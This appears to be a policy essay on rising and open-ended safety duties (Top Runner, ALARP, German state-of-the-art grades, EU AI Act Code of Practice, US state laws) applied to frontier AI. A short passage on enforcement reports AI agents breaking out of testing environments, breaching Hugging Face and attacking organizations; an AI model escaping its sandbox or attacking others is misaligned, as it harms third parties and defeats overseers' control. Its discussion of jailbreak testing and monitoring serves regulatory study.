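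Suppose ten owners would normally replace their old cars this year. Each old car emits 10 units of pollution and each new one emits 3, so after replacement the ten would emit 30 units. A stricter standard cuts a new car's emissions to 2 but raises its price, so two of the owners decide to wait. The eight new cars emit 16 units and the two old ones emit 20, for a total of 36, which is 20% more than without the stricter standard. Emissions will fall to 20 once the last two owners buy new cars, but that may take years.

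Applying the new standard to old products as well removes the reason to keep them. The US rules for toxic emissions cover existing plants, though with a lower minimum than for new ones. Top Runner applies only to new sales. An air conditioner in Japan lasts about 15 years, so many of those sold just before the 2006 standard would still have been running in the late 2010s. Governments can also set a date by which old products must comply, or pay owners to scrap them.

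Plants can sometimes leave the stricter category. Since 2018, the EPA has let large polluters switch to the looser standards for small ones once their emissions fall below a set amount. In 2024 it ended this option for plants that emit any of seven especially persistent pollutants, and in 2025 Congress repealed that restriction. Supporters of the repeal said the chance to switch gives plants a reason to cut their emissions. Opponents said the restriction had kept plants from polluting more again. Both effects are plausible, since a plant that switches may be allowed to emit more than it did under the stricter standards.

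### What could rise for AI

An AI version of Top Runner might start with resistance to misuse. Independent testers would spend a fixed number of hours trying to get prohibited help from every leading model and record how often they succeeded. The lowest success rate would become the maximum allowed for all developers a year later.

Comparing results from one year to the next would be difficult. If testers reuse the same attacks, developers will learn to block them, and scores will improve more than safety does. If testers invent new attacks, they measure the current danger, but a 5% failure rate this year means something different from a 5% failure rate last year. Testers could deal with this by running the new attacks on the old models too. Suppose last year's model failed against 2% of last year's attacks, and this year's model fails against 5% of the new ones. If last year's model fails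 against 20% of the new attacks, this year's model is far more resistant, and the failure rate rose because the attackers improved.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the standard would also need to limit refusals of legitimate requests. Top Runner deals with a similar problem by measuring energy use for the same level of usefulness. An AI regulator could also borrow Top Runner's exclusions, so that a heavily restricted model for a few vetted customers didn't set the level for public chatbots. Top Runner allows a larger television to use more electricity, but a more capable model should have to fail less often, because each failure can do more harm.

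Response time is easier to compare from year to year because the unit stays the same. A regulator could measure the hours between a credible report of a jailbreak and a working fix, and shorten the time allowed as developers got faster. Developers could meet the limit by blocking only the exact wording in the report, so testers would need to try variations on the same attack a few days later. They should also look at the slowest fixes, since a good average could hide one dangerous jailbreak that went unfixed for months.

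Security against theft of the weights could rise in levels, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the best-funded governments. Naming each level after a type of attacker keeps the labels stable, but attackers improve, and measures that once stopped a criminal group may not stop it two years later. Thefts are too rare and too easily hidden to provide a useful failure rate, so a regulator would have to rely on inspections and simulated attacks. It would also need to give developers time to change buildings, hardware and staffing.

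Response time therefore looks like the best measure to compare strictly each year, though resistance to misuse is closer to the harm people want to prevent. A standard based on either would have to change faster than Japan's or America's. If a standard takes a year and a half to write, or goes eight years between reviews, the models it was meant to improve could be out of use by then.

What happens to older models depends mainly on who controls them. A developer can update or retire a model that runs on its own servers, but Gruenspecht's effect could still occur if customers kept using an old model because its successor cost more or refused more requests. The regulator could set a date by which every hosted model must comply or be shut down.

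Rising standards are harder to apply to models with downloadable weights. Once people have copies, the developer can't update or recall them, and users can train away the refusals. A stricter standard can apply to new releases, and perhaps to companies that host old weights for others, but it can't reach someone running a private copy. Strict requirements for new downloadable models might also make the old ones more attractive. The old models don't wear out as cars do, because files can be copied indefinitely, so most of the safety work on downloadable models has to happen before release.

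### How the EU revises its rules for AI

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The month before, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. Developers that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's requirements.

The Code requires regular reviews, but developers conduct them themselves. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), each company that signs must reassess its safety framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner after a serious incident or a major change in risk. It must also keep the framework in line with the state of the art. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code a minimum standard and notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. They must define that level in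 advance, but a developer could review its framework every year and leave the level unchanged.

The EU gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Two years is a long time for a hosted model, and some developers will probably have retired theirs before the deadline. Copies of older downloadable models will remain in circulation.

The AI Act also directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge. Reviews have been expected at least every two years, which would put the first around the middle of 2027. The Act does not require a revised Code to be stricter.

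Formal technical standards could eventually take over some of the Code's role, because the Act lets developers show compliance by following approved European standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on AI standards but fell behind their original 2025 schedule. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. These standards mainly cover high-risk uses such as hiring software, so they don't give frontier developers a ready replacement for the Code.

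The AI Office could use its first review to make the Code more like Top Runner. Developers that sign the Code already have to send the Office a report on each model, including how they tested the safeguards, so the Office could identify the best results and require other developers to match them. But much of that evidence comes from the developers' own tests, and a developer that expected its best score to become the next requirement would have a reason to report a lower one.

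## The case for safety duties with no fixed end point

A standard that rises over time still requires nothing new until somebody writes its next version. The law can instead give a company a permanent duty whose requirements change as knowledge and prices change. British safety law does this with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. German and EU law often use a state-of-the-art clause, under which a company is judged against the best established methods of the day.

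Both duties make the company that runs a system responsible for finding the next improvement. This is attractive for AI because the developer's engineers will probably know about a better filter before the regulator does. The regulator may take a year to hear about it and another year to write it into a rule. With the duty already in force, the developer can't justify leaving the filter out by saying that the model passed its tests at release.

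### A death in a coal mine

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal. A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The law required the mine's owner to keep roofs and sides secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the board argued that it couldn't afford to shore up every road in every mine. The board lost because only roads in danger of collapse needed support, and it had not shown that supporting this one would have cost too much for the risk involved.

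Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", and must weigh the two before an accident happens.

A measure that costs £1.1 million and prevents £1 million of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under *Edwards* the owner must still adopt it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. The burden of proof also differs between countries. Under the US backfit rule, the nuclear regulator usually has to show that a further improvement to an adequately safe plant is worth its cost. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the "reasonably practicable" duty to employers generally. An employer prosecuted there has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

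The result of weighing a safeguard's cost against the harm it would prevent can change after approval. A filter that costs too much this year may become compulsory in two years because computing is cheaper, or because the product has more users and the filter would prevent more harm. British regulators applying ALARP also generally don't let a company remove a working safeguard on the grounds that the savings exceed the value of the added risk.

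The European Commission once argued that ALARP was too lenient. An EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety, but British law required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in 2007. An unqualified duty would be especially hard to apply to general-purpose AI, since no developer can guarantee that nobody will ever use its model to hurt someone. A regulator would have to ban such models or leave the duty unenforced.

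### Bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands. The figures below are guidelines from its 2001 framework and refer to one person's yearly risk of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
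| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Keep the risk ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Usually no further action, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

In British law the ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, although people sometimes think it applies only in the middle band. Inspectors use the bands to decide where to concentrate, and even a company with a very small risk must take a cheap precaution.

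These figures work better for a factory than for a chatbot. Suppose 50 million people use a model, and its bad medical advice kills 50 of them a year. Each user's annual risk is one in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, but few people would call 50 deaths a year from one product acceptable. A regulator that applied these bands to AI would also need a limit on total deaths.

HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents at a single industrial site. Under it, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Such accidents are closer to the catastrophic risks in frontier developers' policies.

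### A filter that costs £2 million a year

In a hypothetical case, a released model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, which its developer expects to cause 0.5 deaths a year. A new filter would cut that to 0.2 and cost £2 million a year to run. We assume that averting one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use for road safety.

0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 deaths averted per year

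0.3 × £2 million = £600,000 of benefit per year

£2 million / £600,000 ≈ 3.3

The filter costs about 3.3 times its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP the developer has to ask whether 3.3 times is grossly disproportionate, and British law has never set a threshold. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectors suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. They suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. HSE has not turned these into a general formula, and it expects companies to argue for a factor that fits the circumstances.

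The table shows when the developer would have to install the filter under each factor, including cases where its estimate of the deaths averted is ten times too high or too low.

| Deaths averted per year | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | £60,000 | 33 | No | No | No |
| 0.3 | £600,000 | 3.3 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | £6 million | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

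If the developer's estimate is right, whether the filter is required depends on the choice of factor. If the true figure is ten times higher, the filter is worth three times its cost, and even an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it. No factor in the table would require it if the true figure is ten times lower. Estimates about AI can easily be off by ten times, and the developer that makes this one would also have to pay for the filter.

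A regulator could make the estimate easier to challenge by asking for the break-even point. With a factor of 3, the developer must install the filter if it would avert at least a third of a death a year, or one death every three years. To avoid installing it, the developer would have to show that it would avert fewer deaths than that. Reviewers could check this claim against incident reports and tests more easily than a bare estimate of 0.3.

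The developer's £2 million figure also excludes the harm to users whose legitimate requests the filter refuses. The EU's medical device rules offer a possible model for handling this. They require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could reject a filter because it blocks too much useful medical advice, but not merely because it is expensive.

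### When one failure could kill thousands

An expected 0.5 deaths a year could mean one death every other year or a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The calculation for the filter is the same in both cases, and with a factor of 3 the developer would not have to install it in either.

HSE's guideline for large accidents sets a limit of one in 5,000. A one-in-2,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is well above that, so the developer would have to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, whatever the cost. The filter would bring the chance down to exactly one in 5,000, but even that might not be enough, because HSE based the limit on an accident that kills 50 people.

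The risk calculation becomes less useful as the possible harm grows. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those in older industries. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". In their view, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases the problem, because a developer may deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

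But ALARP doesn't solve this by itself. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost can be disproportionate and the developer can never stop. Counting only the eight billion people now alive makes the harm finite, but the value of a safeguard then depends on how much it lowers the probability of extinction, which no existing test can measure. A safeguard that lowers the yearly probability by one in a million would avert 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth £16 billion at £2 million per death. If it lowers the probability by one in a billion, it is worth £16 million a year.

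For such risks a developer can still compare safeguards. If two filters each cost £2 million, and one halves the chance of a catastrophe while the other cuts it by a tenth, the developer should start with the one that halves it. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect that ranking. But the developer can't use the ranking to decide when to stop adding safeguards, so a regulator would also need a fixed limit on the probability, as in HSE's guideline.

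Feakins and colleagues also show how a developer might document its reasoning. In their example, a model has learned facts relevant to weapons from its training data, and the developer can't completely remove those facts. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, records the risk that remains, and trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain a court can overrule that decision, but the duty is much weaker if the developer is both the risk owner and the final judge.

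### What counts as good practice

British inspectors usually start by asking whether a company follows established good practice for its industry. They use calculations when the practice is unclear or the hazard is new. Good practice often comes from standards and official codes that specialists have argued over for years. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable standards from which a developer could work out its own safety requirements.

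Common practice can also be poor. If every developer uses the same weak filter, a duty to follow common practice would not require any of them to improve it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in its 1978 decision on a fast-breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar. The court had to decide whether parliament could make a nuclear license depend on an open-ended technical standard. It upheld the law and explained three grades of duty in German legislation.

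The mildest grade is the "generally accepted rules of technology". This duty is fairly easy to apply because a court only has to find out what most practitioners accept. But these rules always lag behind new developments.

The "state of technology" is stricter. It requires companies to keep up with the latest technical developments, even if most companies haven't yet adopted the better method. Courts and officials then have to enter disputes among engineers about what is necessary, suitable and avoidable. Germany's main pollution law uses this grade.

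Nuclear law uses the strictest grade, the "state of science and technology". An applicant must take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, and if nobody can build them yet, the authorities must refuse the license. The court accepted that people have to live with some risk beyond the limits of practical reason, provided that science and technology have made the damage practically impossible.

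The judges also reasoned that fixed rules would tend to hinder both technical progress and the protection of people's rights, whereas an open standard that refers to current knowledge would keep that protection up to date.

Suppose most AI developers use a simple word filter, one company has a far better classifier, and researchers agree that neither would stop a skilled attacker from getting help with a biological weapon. The mildest grade would let developers keep the word filter. The middle grade would push them toward the classifier. Under the nuclear grade, a regulator would have to refuse to approve the model until somebody invented an adequate defense.

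### The wording in EU law

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act contains the main safety duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the wording of that duty doesn't mention the state of the art. The Act therefore ties the quality of the tests to current knowledge more clearly than it ties the quality of the safeguards.

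The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. One of the recitals that open its safety chapter says that signatories will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Hardly any current safeguard could do that conclusively. But "often" leaves room for argument, and the recital only guides how the commitments after it are read.

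Those commitments expressly require state-of-the-art methods for a developer's safety framework, model evaluations, risk modeling and risk estimation. Under the Code, safeguards such as filters and refusal training must be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". As the glossary defines it, an appropriate measure may rely on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer could therefore argue that best practice is enough for its filters. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, could answer that the recital usually calls for more.

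The glossary defines two standards that roughly match the two milder German grades. Best practice is what developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Nothing in the glossary matches the nuclear grade, but the Code does not allow signatories to proceed with a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable.

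Many of the Act's most consequential provisions for frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", according to Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the Act, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The Code binds only those who sign it. As of August 2025, Meta had declined to sign and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but has to show this in some other way.

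### Who decides what the state of the art is

Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures are state of the art, or what to do when experts disagree. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from an Oxford research group and its partners. They argue that developers' practice alone can't determine the state of the art, since it is supposed to go beyond what developers already accept. In their view, academics, civil society groups and independent experts should also be able to advance it if their claims stand up to scrutiny.

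The memo proposes three criteria, which it bases on precedents in EU law. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by a nonprofit that helped write the memo, explains them in more detail:

- Availability means that developers can actually adopt the measure. Its inventor may keep some details private if publishing them would create a security problem or make the measure less effective.
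- Proportionality means that the measure gives a good return in safety for the burden it imposes. Where the risk is high or uncertain, developers should accept a greater burden.
- Verifiability means that outsiders can check the evidence, for example by repeating an experiment.

Suppose a university team builds a monitor that catches twice as many jailbreaks as current filters. The team would send its evidence to the AI Office. A second laboratory would repeat the tests, and the Office would ask whether the monitor works on a commercial model with millions of users and what it would cost. It could consult the Scientific Panel, its group of independent expert advisers. If the monitor passed, the Office would tell developers that the state of the art had changed, and a developer still using only the old filters would have to explain why.

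Like ALARP, the proportionality test requires more spending when the danger is greater or less certain. But it applies to a method's use by developers in general, while ALARP applies to one company's next step. A method could be too expensive to become the general standard but still cheap for a developer that already has the necessary equipment, and ALARP would probably require that developer to use it.

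Eder and colleagues' process depends on evidence that is often missing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". In a young field, the most advanced method may be one that nobody has tested properly, so a regulator could require something impressive but useless. The verifiability criterion would help prevent that, but it would also slow the adoption of safeguards against rare disasters, because good evidence for those takes longest to collect.

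Developers also know things that outside experts don't, and the ratchet effect gives a company with a better filter a reason not to disclose it. To encourage disclosure, the Code says that equally good but more efficient methods should count as advances and be considered for wider use. Signatories must also be ready to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. Neither provision would reveal a filter that a company built and never used.

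The Future Society recommends that the AI Office publish guidance on assessing effectiveness and set up secure channels for anyone to submit evidence. It also wants a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The register seems the most useful of these ideas, because a developer could look up what the AI Office expects and a court could see what it listed when the developer made its decision. The AI Office would have to update the register quickly, or developers would treat an old entry as the limit of their duty.

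### Vague duties and how to enforce them

An open-ended duty can be so vague that nobody knows when a company has broken it. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the European technology policy think tank interface, describes the regulator's choice between very specific rules, which may be obsolete before they take effect, and vague ones, which leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU wrote the AI Act broadly and relied on the Code to fill in the details. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code still gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system.

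US nuclear officials make a similar complaint about their own open-ended duty on radiation doses, which they now want to abolish. But Britain has enforced ALARP for decades, and its method partly answers the complaint. Inspectors can order improvements before anyone is hurt, and courts have built up case law. HSE can also approve codes of practice. If a prosecutor shows that a company ignored a relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it proves that it complied with the law in some other way.

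This arrangement combines a firm starting point with an open-ended duty. A company can choose its own method, but it needs good evidence if it departs from the code. Following the code doesn't excuse it from taking further precautions that are plainly reasonable. An AI regulator could use a register of state-of-the-art measures in the same way, once it had enough inspectors to check what developers were doing.

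For now, the EU relies heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell noted that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Relying on self-declarations is a particular problem for a state-of-the-art clause, because a regulator needs to see a company's safeguards to compare them with those of other companies.

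### Whether the duties reach models already on the market

ALARP applies for as long as a company runs the hazardous activity. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry introduced in 1965. In the older industries, engineers keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, but most safety cases for frontier AI focus on the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case nobody uses to manage risk can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made.

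Whether a state-of-the-art clause still applies after approval depends on where the legislature puts it. The clause in Kalkar was a condition for getting a license, so by itself it applied only at the time of approval. Germany's pollution law applies its clause to operating a plant as well as building one, so the duty continues after the permit is granted.

The Code takes the second approach. Signatories must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout a model's life, with a schedule of monitoring and reports. If a released model's risks are, or will soon be, unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Code also gives a major advance in evaluation methods as one example of a reason to revisit the argument that an existing model is safe enough. So although the Act ties its state-of-the-art wording to testing, better testing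 can still lead to better safeguards.

But under the Code, a developer's safeguards have to make the systemic risks acceptable by criteria that the developer has written and justified. Once they do, the Code, unlike ALARP, doesn't clearly require another improvement just because it would be cheap. In the invented filter example, a developer that had already judged 0.5 deaths a year acceptable could probably decline the £50,000 filter under the Code, but would have to install it under ALARP because the benefit is £600,000.

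The Code also has looser rules for some older models. Developers can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", and if the new one is similarly safe or safer, some of the duties on outside testing and reporting no longer apply. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is a mild form of grandfathering, and it means that a flaw nobody noticed in the old model could make a new one look safe by comparison.

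Under the Code's security commitment, a developer no longer has to protect a model from theft once somebody else offers a more capable one for download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than what is freely available. One company's decision to publish its weights can therefore lower the security that the Code requires of everybody with a weaker model.

For a downloadable model, a continuing duty covers only what the developer still controls after release, such as its own hosted version and its advice to users. A duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would have most of its effect earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

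### Enforcement so far

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

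The first serious test involves AI agents that broke out of testing environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its model Claude had attacked three organizations. In September a Commission spokesman told OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

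According to Uuk, the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A continuing duty is meant to prompt that last question. The answers are not public, so it is unclear whether the companies had already improved their safeguards or did so because the Commission asked.

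As of December 6, the Commission had imposed no penalty and said it had only sent requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Nobody has yet had to defend a safeguard as state of the art before the AI Office or a court.

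The investigations may not settle that question either. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Such a decision would do little to clarify how much a developer must keep improving a model that its customers have been using for a year.

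## The case for approvals that can be reopened

A duty to keep improving a model means little if the developer can neglect that duty and still sell the model. Supporters of reopenable approvals want the right to sell to depend on how safe the model is now, regardless of how it scored before release. A developer that can lose its approval, or has to renew it, has a reason to find and fix problems before a regulator does.

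The developer first monitors how people use the model and which attacks get past its safeguards, and reports serious incidents to the regulator. The developer, the regulator or an outside tester then repeats the risk assessment with the new information. If the residual risk is no longer acceptable, the regulator orders a change, and withdraws the approval if the developer can't or won't make it. If an early step fails, the later ones can't work, because the regulator can't order a fix for a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

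Approvals can also expire on a fixed date. The developer then has to show that the model is still safe, whereas a regulator that reopens a permanent approval usually has to show that something is wrong. Expiry therefore helps most with rare catastrophes, where neither side has much evidence. More frequent reviews also find flaws sooner. If flaws arise at random times and nobody looks for them between reviews, the average flaw goes unnoticed for half the interval, which is five years if reviews happen every ten years and three months if they happen every six months.

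### Nuclear plants every ten years

A 2014 amendment to the EU's nuclear safety directive requires operators to reassess every plant at least every ten years. The operator checks that the plant still complies with its design and that aging hasn't weakened it, then compares it with current research, operating experience and international standards to look for further improvements. The directive's safety goal for new plants is also the reference for old ones, and operators must make "reasonably practicable" improvements to them in good time. In the United States, by contrast, the backfit rule usually requires the regulator to justify such changes.

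French reactor licenses have no end date, so the regulator sets the terms for continued operation at a review every ten years. In February 2021 it set those terms for the country's 32 oldest reactors, which were approaching or had passed 40 years of service. It told the operator, EDF, to bring the reactors closer to the safety of the newest French design, including by adding equipment to stop a melted core from burning through the concrete floor. EDF makes some of the changes during a long shutdown and the rest a few years later. Because the regulator wrote one list of changes for all 32 reactors, each reactor's review brings upgrades.

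A review can also lead to a plant closing without anyone banning it. The Swiss regulator, which also requires a review every ten years, wanted extensive upgrades at the Mühleberg plant before it would accept long-term operation. The owner decided in 2013 to close the plant in 2019 because of the cost of the upgrades and low electricity prices.

These cases are good evidence that scheduled reviews lead to physical changes. They are weaker evidence that the reviews reduce risk, because serious accidents are too rare to compare rates before and after, and because the Fukushima accident had already put pressure on every European operator to upgrade. The main obstacle to using this approach for AI is the schedule, since developers would retire most models long before their first ten-year review.

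### Medical devices after approval

US regulators watch medical devices more continuously. The FDA can make follow-up studies a condition of approving a high-risk device, and can order studies of many devices already on sale if their failure could seriously hurt patients. Manufacturers must generally report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused within 30 days, or within five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. The FDA can order a recall, though manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily.

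Follow-up studies take a long time, and many never finish. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted what had become of the studies the FDA had required since 2007 or 2008:

| Type of study | Number | Completed | Ongoing | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of approval | 313 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Ordered for devices on sale | 392 | 2% | 10% | 88% |

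Rathi and colleagues, writing in the medical journal JAMA the same year, looked at 28 high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011. Manufacturers had completed six of the 33 follow-up studies the FDA required. Some of the others were unfinished for good reasons, such as a plan to follow patients for many years, but doctors choosing an implant in the meantime had to do so without the results.

The high share of inactive studies is not as bad as it looks, because some manufacturers stopped selling a device rather than study it. This happened with surgical mesh that doctors implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. The FDA warned about complications in 2008 and began ordering studies in 2012, and most manufacturers left the market. In April 2019 the agency ordered the last two to stop selling the mesh for this use, because they hadn't shown that its benefits outweighed its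 risks. Reopening the approvals protected future patients, but mainly by removing products rather than improving them, and it took 11 years from the first warning.

Reopenable approvals can also discourage improvement. If every change to a device needs a new review, a manufacturer may leave a mediocre version unchanged. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

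Suppose a company sells software that flags strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided the new version catches at least 95% of strokes in a test set kept out of training and raises no more false alarms than the old version. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

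The plan permits improvements but doesn't require any. It also works best for a product with one measurable job. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, but a developer and a regulator could agree on a plan for one safeguard, such as a filter. The developer could install a stricter filter within hours of discovering a jailbreak, as long as the new version stayed within the plan's limits on missed attacks and wrongly refused requests.

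### Monitoring and reports under the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed rules for watching an AI model after release. Its suggested methods include rewards for people who find flaws, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and to the model's written reasoning where it exists. The version with few safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

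Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must reassess the model and update the report. Other grounds for an update include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a near miss involving a similar model from another company. The developer must finish the reassessment before releasing any change of its own that calls for an update.

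For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last one. But that exception doesn't account for attackers, who may have learned to defeat the model's safeguards in that time. The developer must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been undermined, but whether it finds such grounds depends largely on how hard it looks for them.

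Incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

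The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days after that. The first report must cover what, "if anything", the developer has done or plans to do in response. A developer could therefore file on time and accurately report that it plans no changes. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the risk was still acceptable, which requires staff who can judge the evidence. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

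Outsiders can do little of this checking because, as CSET points out, developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can penalize a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking its own published framework, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to withdraw a model.

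New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and annual reviews, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The requirements are similar enough that a developer can plan for several laws at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

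Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first state law of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a developer that promised to test for jailbreaks every month and stopped in March. If the developer promised very little in its framework, though, it could pass the audit with a model that is no safer than it was at release.

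### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it, through a program for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through this program, according to Fortune (2026).

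The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch. If so, the government reopened that approval within three days.

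On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

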